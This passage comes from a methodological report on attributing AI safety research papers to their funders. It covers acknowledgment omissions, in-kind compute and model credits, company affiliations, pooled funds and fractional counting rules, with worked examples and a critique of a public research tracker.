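For Funder A, this gives 200 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 200. The two shares are equal in this example, but in practice they can differ widely, and estimating them requires two separate samples.

### Measuring both errors

A funder's own records are an imperfect standard for testing acknowledgments because they also have gaps, as the study of the Austrian Science Fund found. Mugabushaka adds that grantees may report papers that the grant did not support, or leave out ones that break the funder's conditions, such as a requirement to make papers free to read.

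The Dutch Research Council's publications allow a rough estimate of how often authors name no funder. Web of Science had funding information for 83% of the publications that researchers reported. In the British cancer study, it had this information for about 93% of the papers that named a funder. If it did equally well on the Dutch publications, about 89% of them named a funder and 11% named none.

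The share that left out the Dutch council itself is probably higher, because some authors will have named only their other funders. But the council may not have really supported some of the reported papers, in which case the authors were right to leave it out. The estimate is also a poor guide to AI safety philanthropies, because the council prescribes an acknowledgment and Coefficient does not.

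A direct test for a safety funder would start from its grants:

1. Draw a random sample of grants from the funder's list, including grants with no known papers.
2. Ask each grantee which papers the money supported and what it paid for.
3. Read those papers and calculate the share that do not name the funder.
4. Draw a separate random sample of papers that do name it, ask their authors what the grant paid for, and calculate the share for which the answer is nothing.

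The third step measures omitted acknowledgments and the fourth measures excess ones. Asking grantees for their papers before showing them any list is important because people tend to confirm the papers in front of them and forget the rest.

Suppose grantees list 120 papers and 78 of them acknowledge the funder. The acknowledgment rate is then 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 73%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a professor with ten papers will probably acknowledge the funder in all of them or in none. A sample of 60 grantees with two papers each would be more informative than one of 12 grantees with ten each.

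Private grants would bias even a careful test, because they are not on the public list. Suppose they make up 16% of a fund's grants and lead to as many papers per grant as public ones. If 65% of papers from public grants name the fund but only 20% of those from private grants do, the test would give a rate of about 65%, while the overall rate is 58%. The fund could prevent this bias by drawing the sample itself and contacting all the grantees in confidence.

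Some funders publish lists of papers that could save part of this work. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 report publications* lists selected outputs from its awardees, including papers from its Science of Trustworthy AI programme at NeurIPS 2025. A researcher could check how many of those papers name Schmidt Sciences. But the funder may have chosen its most impressive papers, whose authors may acknowledge funding more carefully. If staff found the papers by searching for the funder's name, nearly all of them would appear to acknowledge it, whatever the true rate. It is worth asking how the funder compiled its list before using it to estimate an acknowledgment rate.

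## Compute credits, company salaries and fellowships

A complete list of grants, including private ones, would still miss much of the support for AI safety research. Some researchers receive computing time instead of money, many draw a company salary, and others hold fellowships without knowing who funds them. Each kind of support needs its own column in the data. Otherwise, a few hundred dollars of model credits would count the same as years of salary.

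### The CAIS compute cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, gives outside researchers free time on its cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* restrict the cluster to machine-learning safety projects approved by CAIS staff. Approval normally lasts for one or two four-month periods, which end shortly after major conference deadlines. Project leaders must report on their research at the end of each period to keep their access.

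CAIS asks cluster users to include this sentence in their acknowledgments, followed by a disclaimer about the authors' opinions: "This research was supported by the Center for AI Safety Compute Cluster." The sentence is easy to search for, but it doesn't give a project number or amount. CAIS's policies allow it to suspend users who use the cluster for unapproved topics, but they set no penalty for omitting the acknowledgment.

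The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2024) reported that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, with 77 of those papers in that year. In 2025, the CAIS website listed only about 50 papers and linked to a Google Scholar profile for the rest. Some entries name one person where the paper probably had several authors. The list includes papers by CAIS's own staff and work on Android malware and software vulnerabilities, which a narrow definition of AI safety might exclude.

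This list could help measure how often users acknowledge the cluster. A researcher would set aside the papers by CAIS staff, read the rest and count how many contain the sentence. Users agree that CAIS may feature their group or paper on its website, and CAIS can learn from the regular reports about papers that never mention the cluster. The researcher would still want to ask how CAIS chose the 50.

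The same acknowledgment can represent very different amounts of computing, because approved projects have no limit on GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The cluster's size has also changed. The CAIS website described 256 GPUs in 2025, but by December the Center for AI Safety's technical documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, listed 80. If the cluster ran non-stop for a year and supported 77 papers, the average would be about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper with 256 GPUs, or about 9,100 with 80. These averages are upper limits because no cluster is always busy, and individual projects could be far from the average.

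In 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety. Schmidt Sciences had selected 27 projects for its AI Safety Science programme and offered them computing from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences* describes one of them, a project to build tests of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

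A paper from such a project could thank three organisations because of one award, and full counting would then credit all three. It is better to record the award once, under Schmidt Sciences, with CAIS and OpenAI as in-kind supporters. If a recent paper by outside researchers thanks only CAIS, it is worth checking whether its authors are Schmidt Sciences grantees.

### Credits and early access from AI companies

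OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers credits for running their models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 per application for research on safety, fairness and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic limits its programme to safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants normally get $1,000, and a few get more.

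The number of awards can differ from the number of papers that used them. Anthropic advises research programmes with many members to apply through one account and share the credits, so a dozen papers could depend on one award. An award can also lead to no paper. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that unused credits expire after a year and that researchers can't take them to a new institution.

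Some model access has no price. In its *Early Access Terms* (2024), OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to use models, including o3-mini, before release. Anthropic gave selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

In-kind support should include only what a provider gave to a paper's researchers in particular, so models that anyone can download should not count. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used at least one pretrained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. Counting each model as support would make a few technology companies the funders of almost the whole field.

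### What in-kind support is worth

A study can value in-kind support at its list price or at its cost to the provider, or simply record whether a paper had any. These figures are invented:

| Support for one paper | List price | Provider's cost | Any support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of credits, of which the authors used $400 | $400 | $150 | Yes |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | $20,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
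| Early access to an unreleased model | None | Unknown | Yes |

The computing time is worth 50 times as much as the credits at list price and 80 times as much at cost, but the last column has the same entry for both.

List prices are easy to find and suit a question such as how much money a university saved, although researchers who had to pay might have run a smaller experiment. List prices also overstate what the provider gave up. The provider's cost is a better measure of its contribution, but outsiders rarely know it. For an AI company, that cost may depend on whether the computers would otherwise have stood idle or served paying customers.

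A count of papers usually has to record a funder's support as "yes" or "no", because acknowledgments seldom include amounts. Each funder's total should appear with and without in-kind support. If 100 papers name a company and 85 thank it only for credits, readers need both totals, 100 and 15. Any quantity a paper gives is best recorded in its original unit, such as GPU-hours on a particular chip, because prices change and someone can convert it later.

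The division between money and in-kind support is sometimes arbitrary. In a Schmidt Sciences call reproduced by the grant directory Granted AI, applicants could request either money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. A study that ignored in-kind support could therefore count one project and miss another with the same needs.

### Company authors and company acknowledgments

Company researchers rarely acknowledge their salaries as funding, so the company's support has to be inferred from their affiliations. Two studies of industry involvement show how much the results depend on the measure used.

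For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding downloaded 10,807 papers from ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR for 2015 to 2019. They classed a paper as purely academic if its affiliations included none of 34 company names. They then searched the acknowledgments of these academic papers, and roughly 15% to 20% contained a company name.

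A search for names can't tell a Google grant from a note thanking a Google employee for comments, so some of these papers probably had no company funding. The search would also miss any company not on its list, which includes the Vector Institute, a Canadian non-profit, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, but not OpenAI. Anyone repeating the study for AI safety would need a new list.

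Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at affiliations instead. They classified author affiliations in 58,687 language-processing papers by searching for brand names, abbreviations such as "Ltd" and words such as "University". At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and all authors did in 2.68%.

Bosten and Kleinberg's 27.65% counts papers with an industry co-author, while Hagendorff and Meding excluded such papers before searching acknowledgments for their 15–20%. If 27.65% of papers have an industry author and 15% to 20% of the rest name a company in their acknowledgments, then 39% to 42% have some visible connection to industry. This is only an illustration, since the studies cover different conferences and years, and the true figure for any one field could be quite different.

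Gnewuch and colleagues found that 11% of papers from 2018 to 2022 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main language-processing conferences, acknowledged company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg found an industry author on 32% of ACL papers and 35% of EMNLP papers, though over a longer period. Industry authorship was thus about three times as common as acknowledged company funding. Part of the gap may come from funders that Scopus missed, but Gnewuch and colleagues also expected a lower figure than affiliation studies report because they counted only direct funding.

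Acknowledgments can also fail to show growth in industry involvement. In Hagendorff and Meding's data, the share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, but the share of purely academic papers that named a company in their acknowledgments did not clearly change. Hagendorff and Meding also found only three papers with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although this was before NeurIPS began asking for financial disclosures.

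### How much one company co-author should count

Suppose a paper has five authors, one of whom works for an AI company. The company's credit depends on the rule:

| Rule | Company's credit |
|---|---|
| Any company author counts | 1 |
| Credit in proportion to authors | 0.2 |
| The majority of authors decides | 0 |

Aitken and colleagues used the first rule because even one company author probably gives a team access to the company's resources. It put 44 of their 100 papers in the industry group. They found little change when they repeated their main analysis with a majority rule, but that analysis looked at which work the papers cited, so it doesn't show how much the choice of rule affects a count of papers.

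Strauss and colleagues divided credit in proportion to authors, which gave OpenAI 64 papers and Anthropic 62 in their collection of generative AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg's results show how much the shares produced by these rules can differ. If credit is divided in proportion to authors, industry's share of the language-processing papers must be between 2.68% and 27.65%. If company employees accounted for a hypothetical 40% of authorship on the mixed papers, industry's share would be about 13%.

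The "any author" rule is right for counting the papers that company staff worked on. Dividing each paper equally among its authors better estimates how much of the work companies paid for, although it assumes every author spent equal time on the paper and earned the same salary. It also doesn't show who led the work. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) identified 1,919 collaborations between companies and academia among 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI. Most of these collaborations had an academic as first author.

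Affiliations can also be wrong or incomplete. Hagendorff and Meding could not detect researchers who worked for both a university and a company but listed only one. A doctoral student may list a company after a summer internship even though a university grant paid for the rest of the year. When an author lists two employers, a reasonable default is to split that author's share equally between them.

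Universities pay salaries just as companies do, so a study that credits Google for its employees' time but doesn't credit a university for a professor's will exaggerate companies' share of support. The study should therefore record employer support in a separate column, for companies and universities alike. Comparisons of outside funders can then leave that column out, and comparisons of companies with universities can include it.

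A study of AI safety papers needs to sort employers into at least four groups: companies, universities, governments and non-profits. Yamauchi and Katsurai matched affiliations to the Research Organization Registry and counted every type of organisation except companies as academic. Bosten and Kleinberg also grouped non-profits with universities. Either scheme would count a paper from FAR.AI as academic, although philanthropies pay for much of FAR.AI's work. Difficult cases take time to sort. People spent about 35 hours checking the 1,842 institutions on which Yamauchi and Katsurai's automatic methods disagreed.

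Trends in affiliation also vary between conferences. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, and found that the share with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Among the language-processing papers that Bosten and Kleinberg studied, the share peaked at 36% in 2022. A fall at conferences may only mean that companies are publishing elsewhere.

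### Fellowships and research non-profits

Fellowships can hide company funding as easily as philanthropic funding. Anthropic announced a programme that would fund 10 to 15 outside researchers for six months and match them with mentors from its staff. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI's fellows receive a monthly stipend and credits for computing and models, and they can work at Constellation, a non-profit in Berkeley, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. If a fellow's paper gives Constellation as the affiliation and has no acknowledgment, software would not connect it to OpenAI.

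Research non-profits can add several more steps between a donor and a paper. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* also lists the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, among FAR.AI's principal supporters. The AI Safety Fund's own backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences therefore supports FAR.AI both directly and through the fund.

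The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund until 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over. A grantee might reasonably thank the fund or whichever organisation was managing it. A reader could not tell from any of these names that four AI companies had contributed to the fund.

To trace such a chain:

1. Record the programme exactly as the paper names it.
2. Find out who paid for the programme while the authors were doing the work, using its annual reports and the donors' lists of grants.
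3. Calculate each donor's share of the programme's budget.
4. If a donor is itself a pooled fund, repeat steps 2 and 3 for that fund and multiply the shares.
5. Label any part of the budget with no known donor as unknown.

Suppose a fellowship programme spends $5 million in a year, and its fellows write 50 papers that thank only the programme. Donor A gave $3 million, or 60% of the budget. A pooled fund gave $1 million, and Donor A supplied 30% of that fund's money. The programme doesn't disclose who gave the remaining $1 million.

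| Source of the money | Share of the budget | Credit in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Donor A, directly | 60% | 30 |
| Donor A, through the pooled fund | 6% | 3 |
| Other donors to the pooled fund | 14% | 7 |
| Unknown | 20% | 10 |

Donor A receives credit for 33 papers, although a count of acknowledgments would give it none. Its true share could be as high as 86% if it also gave the undisclosed money. These credits are estimated from a budget, so they belong in a separate column from papers that name Donor A.

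The calculation assumes that every paper draws on the donors' money in the same proportions. This is reasonable if the donors gave unrestricted money and the programme spent it from one account. It fails if a donor paid for only some of the work. Suppose Donor A had restricted its $3 million to technical research, which cost exactly that amount and produced 20 of the papers, while the other donors paid for policy research, which produced the other 30. Donor A should then get direct credit for 20 papers instead of 30. The budget method would also have linked Donor A to the 30 policy papers, which it did not pay for.

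The assumption also fails if donors joined at different times. A donor whose first payment arrived in 2026 did not pay for papers that fellows finished in 2025, even if those papers appeared at a conference in 2026.

Budgets also cover more than research. FAR.AI planned to spend its new funding on research staff, a technical governance division, fellowships and events, and has not published how much each donor gave or for what. The budget method would therefore credit a donor with papers even if it paid only for workshops. The $30 million also consists of commitments, which may cover several years. For a FAR.AI paper that names no funder, it is safer to list the possible donors and mark their shares as unknown than to divide the credit equally.

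OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million total, or about 21%, according to the AI Security Institute. If the project's grants led to 100 papers, the budget method would credit OpenAI with 21 of them. But the UK government pays for particular projects under its own agreement, and other backers may do the same. OpenAI might therefore have paid the whole cost of some grants and nothing towards the rest. The 21% figure would then be wrong for every individual paper, even if the total of 21 papers were about right. Grantees could settle this by checking their grant agreements to see who pays them.

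## Dividing a paper among several funders

Once researchers have identified a paper's funders, they have to decide how much credit to give each one. Full counting and equal fractional counting require only the funders' names. With more data, they can instead divide the credit by how much each funder paid or by which authors it supported. None of these rules measures whether the paper would have existed without a given funder.

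### Four counting rules

| Rule | A funder's credit for one paper | Question it suits | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | How many papers did the funder support, wholly or partly? | The funder's name |
| Equal fractional counting | 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of funders | How do the papers divide among the funders that authors name? | Every funder's name |
| Weighting by grant size | The funder's money for the paper ÷ all funders' money for the paper | Who paid for the papers? | The amount each funder spent on the paper |
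| Weighting by authors | For each author the funder supported, 1 ÷ (m × k), added together; m is the number of authors and k is the number of funders supporting that author | Who supported the people who wrote the papers? | Which funder supported which author |

A funder's total is the sum of its credits across all the papers.

**Full counting** is the simplest rule, and it works well for one funder at a time. It misleads when someone adds up the funders' totals, because a paper with three funders then counts three times. *Funding Analysis and Grant-to-Publication Linkage*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes this point and includes an example in which 400 papers from one journal in OpenAlex produce 499 pairs of a paper and a funder. The funder's name is missing from 208 of the pairs, probably because OpenAlex had no funding data for those papers. That would leave 291 genuine pairs from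 192 papers, so the funders' full counts would add up to 52% more than the number of papers.

**Equal fractional counting** avoids this problem because the shares of each paper sum to one. But it gives a small travel grant the same weight as the grant that paid for the whole project. If a paper has one main funder, adding a foundation that gave $1,000 for travel to the acknowledgments cuts the main funder's credit from 1 to 1/2. Funders therefore lose credit when their grantees acknowledge every small contribution.

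**Weighting by grant size** would fix that, but acknowledgments rarely include amounts. Using the full value of each grant can also be badly wrong. Suppose Funder A's $600,000 grant supported 12 papers equally, and Funder B's $100,000 grant supported only one of them. Weighting by the full grants gives A 86% of the credit for the shared paper. But A spent only $50,000 on it and B spent $100,000, so A's share should be a third. Weighting in-kind support also requires choosing a price for computing time.

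**Weighting by authors** suits papers whose acknowledgments list support by initials. Suppose Funder A supported three of a paper's four authors, Funder B also supported one of those three, and the fourth had no outside funding. A gets 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8 of the paper and B gets 1/8. The remaining 1/4 belongs to no outside funder. Equal fractional counting would have given A and B half each. Weighting by authors can misallocate credit when authors contributed unequally, and it gives no credit for money spent on computing, data or staff who are not authors.

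### A paper with six sources of support

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how often scientists use foundation models, large pretrained AI systems adaptable to many tasks. Its mix of funding sources makes it a good test of the counting rules, although it isn't about AI safety.

The authors write that Microsoft, "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the work. They then acknowledge research credits from OpenAI, an MIT programme for undergraduate researchers called UROP, and computing time from MIT's SuperCloud and Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center. Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures gets the following credit:

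| Rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 |
| Equal shares among the three organisations that "funded" the work | 1/3 |
| Equal shares among all six sources | 1/6 |
| Weighting by grant size | Unknown, because the paper gives no amounts |
| Weighting by authors | Unknown, because the paper doesn't link authors to grants |

For a count of financial support, 1/3 is the best choice because it follows the authors' own distinction between funding and other help. UROP is a borderline case. If it paid students' wages, it was also a funder, and the share would be 1/4. For a count of all support, the equal-shares rule gives 1/6, but it treats OpenAI's credits as equal to a research grant. The credits may have been worth only $1,000 if they came from OpenAI's programme for outside researchers.

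The slash in "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" could easily cause an error. Good Ventures often paid for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the two names probably refer to one contribution. A program that treats them as separate funders would count four financial funders instead of three and give each a quarter of the paper. Combining the two names later would then give them half the paper instead of a third. Merging the two MIT sources has a smaller effect, raising Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures' share of all support from 1/6 to 1/5.

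Filling in the last two rows of the table would require asking the authors. Only the Sloan grant has a number, and even its total value wouldn't show how much went towards this paper. The statement of author contributions records that Ana Trišović and Neil Thompson acquired the funding, with help from Janakan Sivaloganathan, but not whose salary came from which source. The authors also thank 13 undergraduates for help collecting data. UROP may have paid some of them, but weighting by authors would give it no credit for this because none of them is an author.

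Longer acknowledgments can be divided in even more ways. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* credits six sources of financial support, the Hector Fellow Academy for one author's fellowship, and five providers of other resources. Coefficient Giving's equal share is 1/6 if a study counts only the six financial sources, 1/7 if it adds the fellowship, and 1/12 if it also adds the other resources. Even 1/12 is uncertain, because one of the five providers is "companies sponsoring the Vector Institute", and the paper doesn't specify how many companies that means.

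### Two funders that swap places

The choice of rule can change which funder appears to support the most research. In this invented example, four funders support six papers, and each cell contains the funder's equal share of the paper:

| Paper | Funder A | Funder B | Funder C | Funder D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
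| 5 | | 1 | | |
| 6 | | 1 | | |
| **Full count** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| **Fractional count** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **1** | **1** |

Funder A leads under full counting and Funder B leads under fractional counting. For the six papers, the full counts add up to 13 and the fractional counts add up to six.

If a study reports only "Funder A's share" as a percentage, readers can't tell which rule it used. The share could correctly be given as 67% of the papers (4 of 6), 31% of the acknowledgments (4 of 13) or 25% of the fractional credit (1.5 of 6).

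Fractional counting doesn't necessarily reflect more accurately how much each funder paid. If Funder A had covered 90% of the cost of each of the first four papers, weighting by money would credit it with 3.6 papers and Funder B with 2.1, putting A ahead again. Funders that tend to share costs will score low under equal fractional counting, even when they pay most of the total.

For AI safety, it makes sense to publish both the full count and the equal fractional count, each limited to financial support, along with the list of links between papers and funders so that readers can apply other rules. Where the two counts rank a pair of funders differently, claiming that either one supports more research would also require data on funding amounts. The other two weightings are practical only for a small sample of papers whose authors or funders are willing to supply the details.

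### The Alignment Project and its 16 backers

Pooled funds complicate every rule because one name in an acknowledgment represents many donors. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on teaching models aligned behaviour at an intermediate stage of training, credits grants from "the UK AI Security Institute Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving". Equal fractional counting attributes half of the paper to each.

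If a researcher replaced the Alignment Project with its 16 backers before dividing the credit, the paper would have 17 funders and Coefficient's share would fall from 1/2 to 1/17. To avoid this, we should first divide the credit among the names in the acknowledgment, and then divide the Alignment Project's half among its backers.

Dividing that half requires knowing what each backer contributed, and most of the amounts aren't public. The programme began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions further support from Microsoft and others without giving amounts. Microsoft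 could therefore have contributed anything up to the remaining £6.4 million, or about 24% of the total.

Splitting the credit equally among the 16 backers is a poor substitute for using the real amounts. It would give OpenAI about 6%, although OpenAI supplied about 21% of the money. It might also credit organisations that gave little or no money. Renaissance Philanthropy is one of the backers, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes it only as helping to administer OpenAI's grant.

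Even the 21% depends on whether the £27 million includes cloud computing credits. When the programme launched, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the programme's support included up to £5 million in credits. The February announcements don't separate credits from cash. If £5 million of the total is credits, OpenAI's share of the cash is about 25%.

Acknowledgments are unlikely to fill these gaps. DSIT requires grantees to name both the programme and the department in publicity about a funded project, but its agreement doesn't require them to name the other backers. The midtraining paper's wording would be natural for a project that DSIT funded, but a grantee funded by another backer might write the same thing.

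The Alignment Project's *Clarification Questions* (2025) gives a few clues about who funded a project. It recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in the programme generally, but 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. An 18-month project is therefore more likely to have another funder, though this is weak evidence because the lengths were only recommendations. Companies could also receive venture capital in exchange for equity. A paper from one of these companies might not mention the investor, since authors don't usually thank their employer's shareholders.

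The UK government probably has better data. DSIT's grantees must report the amount, purpose and source of any other money they seek for the same project. These reports contain much of what a researcher would need to weight DSIT's projects by grant size. A researcher could request the figures under the Freedom of Information Act, although DSIT might withhold some.

Researchers could also ask the grantees who paid them. There are only about 60 projects, and the list should stay short for a while because the programme's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Each host organisation signed an agreement with its project's funder, so it should be able to identify the payer. Until someone collects this information, a study should count the Alignment Project as one funder and record the payer, where known, in a separate column.

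Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences each support two pooled funds, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. A study that traces papers back to donors should give each of these four organisations only one full credit for a paper whose acknowledgments name both funds.

### A government programme with a philanthropic partner

A smaller partnership in the United States is easier to divide. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that use machine learning. It describes the programme as a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects.

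Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together supplied about 25% of the planned budget. Dividing the credit equally among the three partners would give them two-thirds, and counting them as one funder would give them half. Both figures are far too high, so equal shares should be used only when the real amounts are unavailable.

The 25% is an average and may be wrong for individual awards. NSF announced the first 11 projects with total funding of $10.9 million. If all of Open Philanthropy's $5 million went to those projects, it provided 46% of their funding and none of the funding for later awards. Only NSF's investment appears in the announcement's headline, so anyone relying on headlines would miss the philanthropic money.

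NSF's standard acknowledgment names only NSF and the award number. The SLES programme has additional award conditions, so its grantees may also have to name the partners. If a paper doesn't name them, a researcher can still look for them in the award's abstract by searching for the award number. For example, the abstract of an NSF award for research on autonomous driving, reproduced in the grant directory GrantEngine, states that a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy supports the work. NSF also told applicants to begin their project titles with "SLES:", so searching its award records for that prefix should find most of the programme's grants.

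Counting award numbers can distort how credit is divided among funders. Six of the first 11 projects involve more than one institution, and NSF allows collaborating institutions to submit separate proposals for a joint project. A paper might therefore list three NSF numbers for one project. If a study counted each number as a separate funder, Coefficient would get a quarter of the credit, instead of half, for a paper with three NSF awards and one Coefficient grant.

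Suppose the programme leads to 40 papers that acknowledge only NSF. A count based on acknowledgments credits Open Philanthropy with none of them. If a researcher adds the missing funder from the award records, full counting credits Open Philanthropy with all 40, and weighting by its share of the planned budget credits it with 10. The main count should still show zero for Open Philanthropy, and a separate column should show the 40 links found only in award records.

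## Judging a finished count: safety papers at three conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker is probably the most detailed public count of who supports AI safety papers at conferences. It builds on the classification described earlier, which found 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, or 4.2% of those accepted. The developers then searched the full text of those papers for the names of safety organisations and funders, and found that 120 credit Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Anyone quoting that number should know that the search could have missed some papers.

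A program searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgments for names from a hand-picked list of organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then labelled each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a mere mention, and chose a primary organisation for each paper, the one that had presumably led the work. The developers could retrieve the text of about 2,300 papers, and about 600 of them had a verified link to at least one name on the list.

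### Two ways to count organisations

The ranking of organisations depends heavily on the counting rule. These are the figures that the developers highlight:

| Organisation | Papers as primary organisation | Papers with any affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | |
| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | 46 | |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | | 74 |
| Anthropic | | 51 |

Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, but the tracker lists it as the primary organisation on only 42. A company counts as primary only if its authors lead the paper, so one DeepMind co-author among university researchers is not enough. On the other 65 papers, DeepMind staff mostly joined work led by others.

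The rule for non-profits is looser: MATS counts as a paper's host even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. The developers also say they assigned some papers to Mila because a member had co-written or mentored them, which would not have been enough for a company. With totals of 48, 46 and 42, this difference could easily decide the order. If Google DeepMind gained seven more papers under the looser rule, it would be first.

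### What the funder counts cover

Open Philanthropy has 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and makes grants, with 8. Open Philanthropy's lead is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 10 and 8 means very little.

The 120 can be expressed as 5% of the papers with text, 20% of the papers with a tracked link, or 87% of the credits that went to these three philanthropies. Only the 5% describes safety papers at the three conferences. The 87% would fall if the list included more philanthropies, and the 20% depends on how many companies and universities the developers chose to track.

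These questions are worth asking about any finished count:

| Question | Answer for the tracker | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which funders and spellings are on the list? | A hand-picked set, which a reader can check in the public code | Anything left off the list gets no papers |
| Does it include government agencies? | The main results name only philanthropies, and large science agencies are probably missing | Government support looks too small |
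| Which text did the program search? | First-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgments | Funders in long acknowledgments or appendices go missing |
| Who checked the matches? | A language model labelled each one | Wrong labels add or remove links |
| Did anyone check the papers without a match? | The developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but give no figure for funders | An unknown number of missing links |
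| Does every link involve money? | The labels don't separate funding from other thanks | Thanks to a funder's staff could count as funding |
| How many papers had no text? | 45 of the 999 from 2026 | Small |

Name changes matter a great deal here because 43% of the tracker's safety papers come from 2026 conferences, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. Suppose the funder supported 50 of the 2026 papers and was named in all of them, half the time by its new name. A list of funder names without "Coefficient Giving" would miss 25 papers, and the funder would appear to be withdrawing from the field. I would expect a careful reader to check first whether the code includes the new name.

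The Long-Term Future Fund will cause a similar problem in future counts. EA Funds is closing it and launching the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The old fund's name will keep appearing in acknowledgments for several years. Anyone repeating the count should include both names and decide in advance whether to combine them.

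Comparing the tracker's list with Manifund's overview of safety funders would also be useful. Schmidt Sciences is a good test because it selected 27 projects for its safety programme and appears in the acknowledgments of two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have come second in the tracker with only ten papers, so Schmidt Sciences either had at most ten, which would be surprisingly low, or was not on the list.

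The language model's check can reject a false match, such as a citation of an Open Philanthropy report, but it can't recover papers the keyword search missed, because it runs only on papers where the search found a match. The developers call their organisation counts a lower bound, which is a fair description of the search, although false matches could still raise an individual count.

### Papers without a tracked link

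About 1,700 of the papers with text had no verified link to a name on the list, but that doesn't mean they were unfunded. Their authors may have thanked the US National Science Foundation, or a listed funder under an unlisted name. They may also have left a funder out, for the reasons given earlier, or worked on a university salary.

By a rough calculation, at least several hundred of the papers without a tracked link probably acknowledge a funder. Gnewuch and colleagues found a recorded funder for 47% of ICLR and ICML papers in Scopus. At that rate, nearly 1,100 of the 2,300 safety papers would have one. Only about 600 have any tracked link, and many of those links are affiliations with companies such as Google DeepMind. This gap is also why I suspect that the large science agencies are missing from the list.

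A short list of funders can't cover all research funding. Dalsgaard and colleagues found that it takes 1,311 funders to account for 80% of the funded publications in their data, and that government funding is concentrated in fewer organisations than corporate or philanthropic funding. So adding the largest national agencies to the tracker's list would probably identify more new links than adding the same number of small philanthropies.

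The same problem affects the tracker's trend in the share of safety papers linked to a tracked organisation or funder. That share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers with text (16%) in 2026. The developers conclude that researchers outside the established safety organisations account for most of the field's growth. They suggest that funders should therefore try to improve the work of researchers already interested in safety, as well as increasing the number of papers.

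The 2019 figure is a poor starting point because it covers only nine papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%. The combined figure for 2019 to 2025 is a better comparison. Subtracting 2026 from the totals leaves roughly 450 linked papers out of 1,329, or 34%. The tracked share in 2026 was about half of that, so the fall is probably not due to chance in a small sample.

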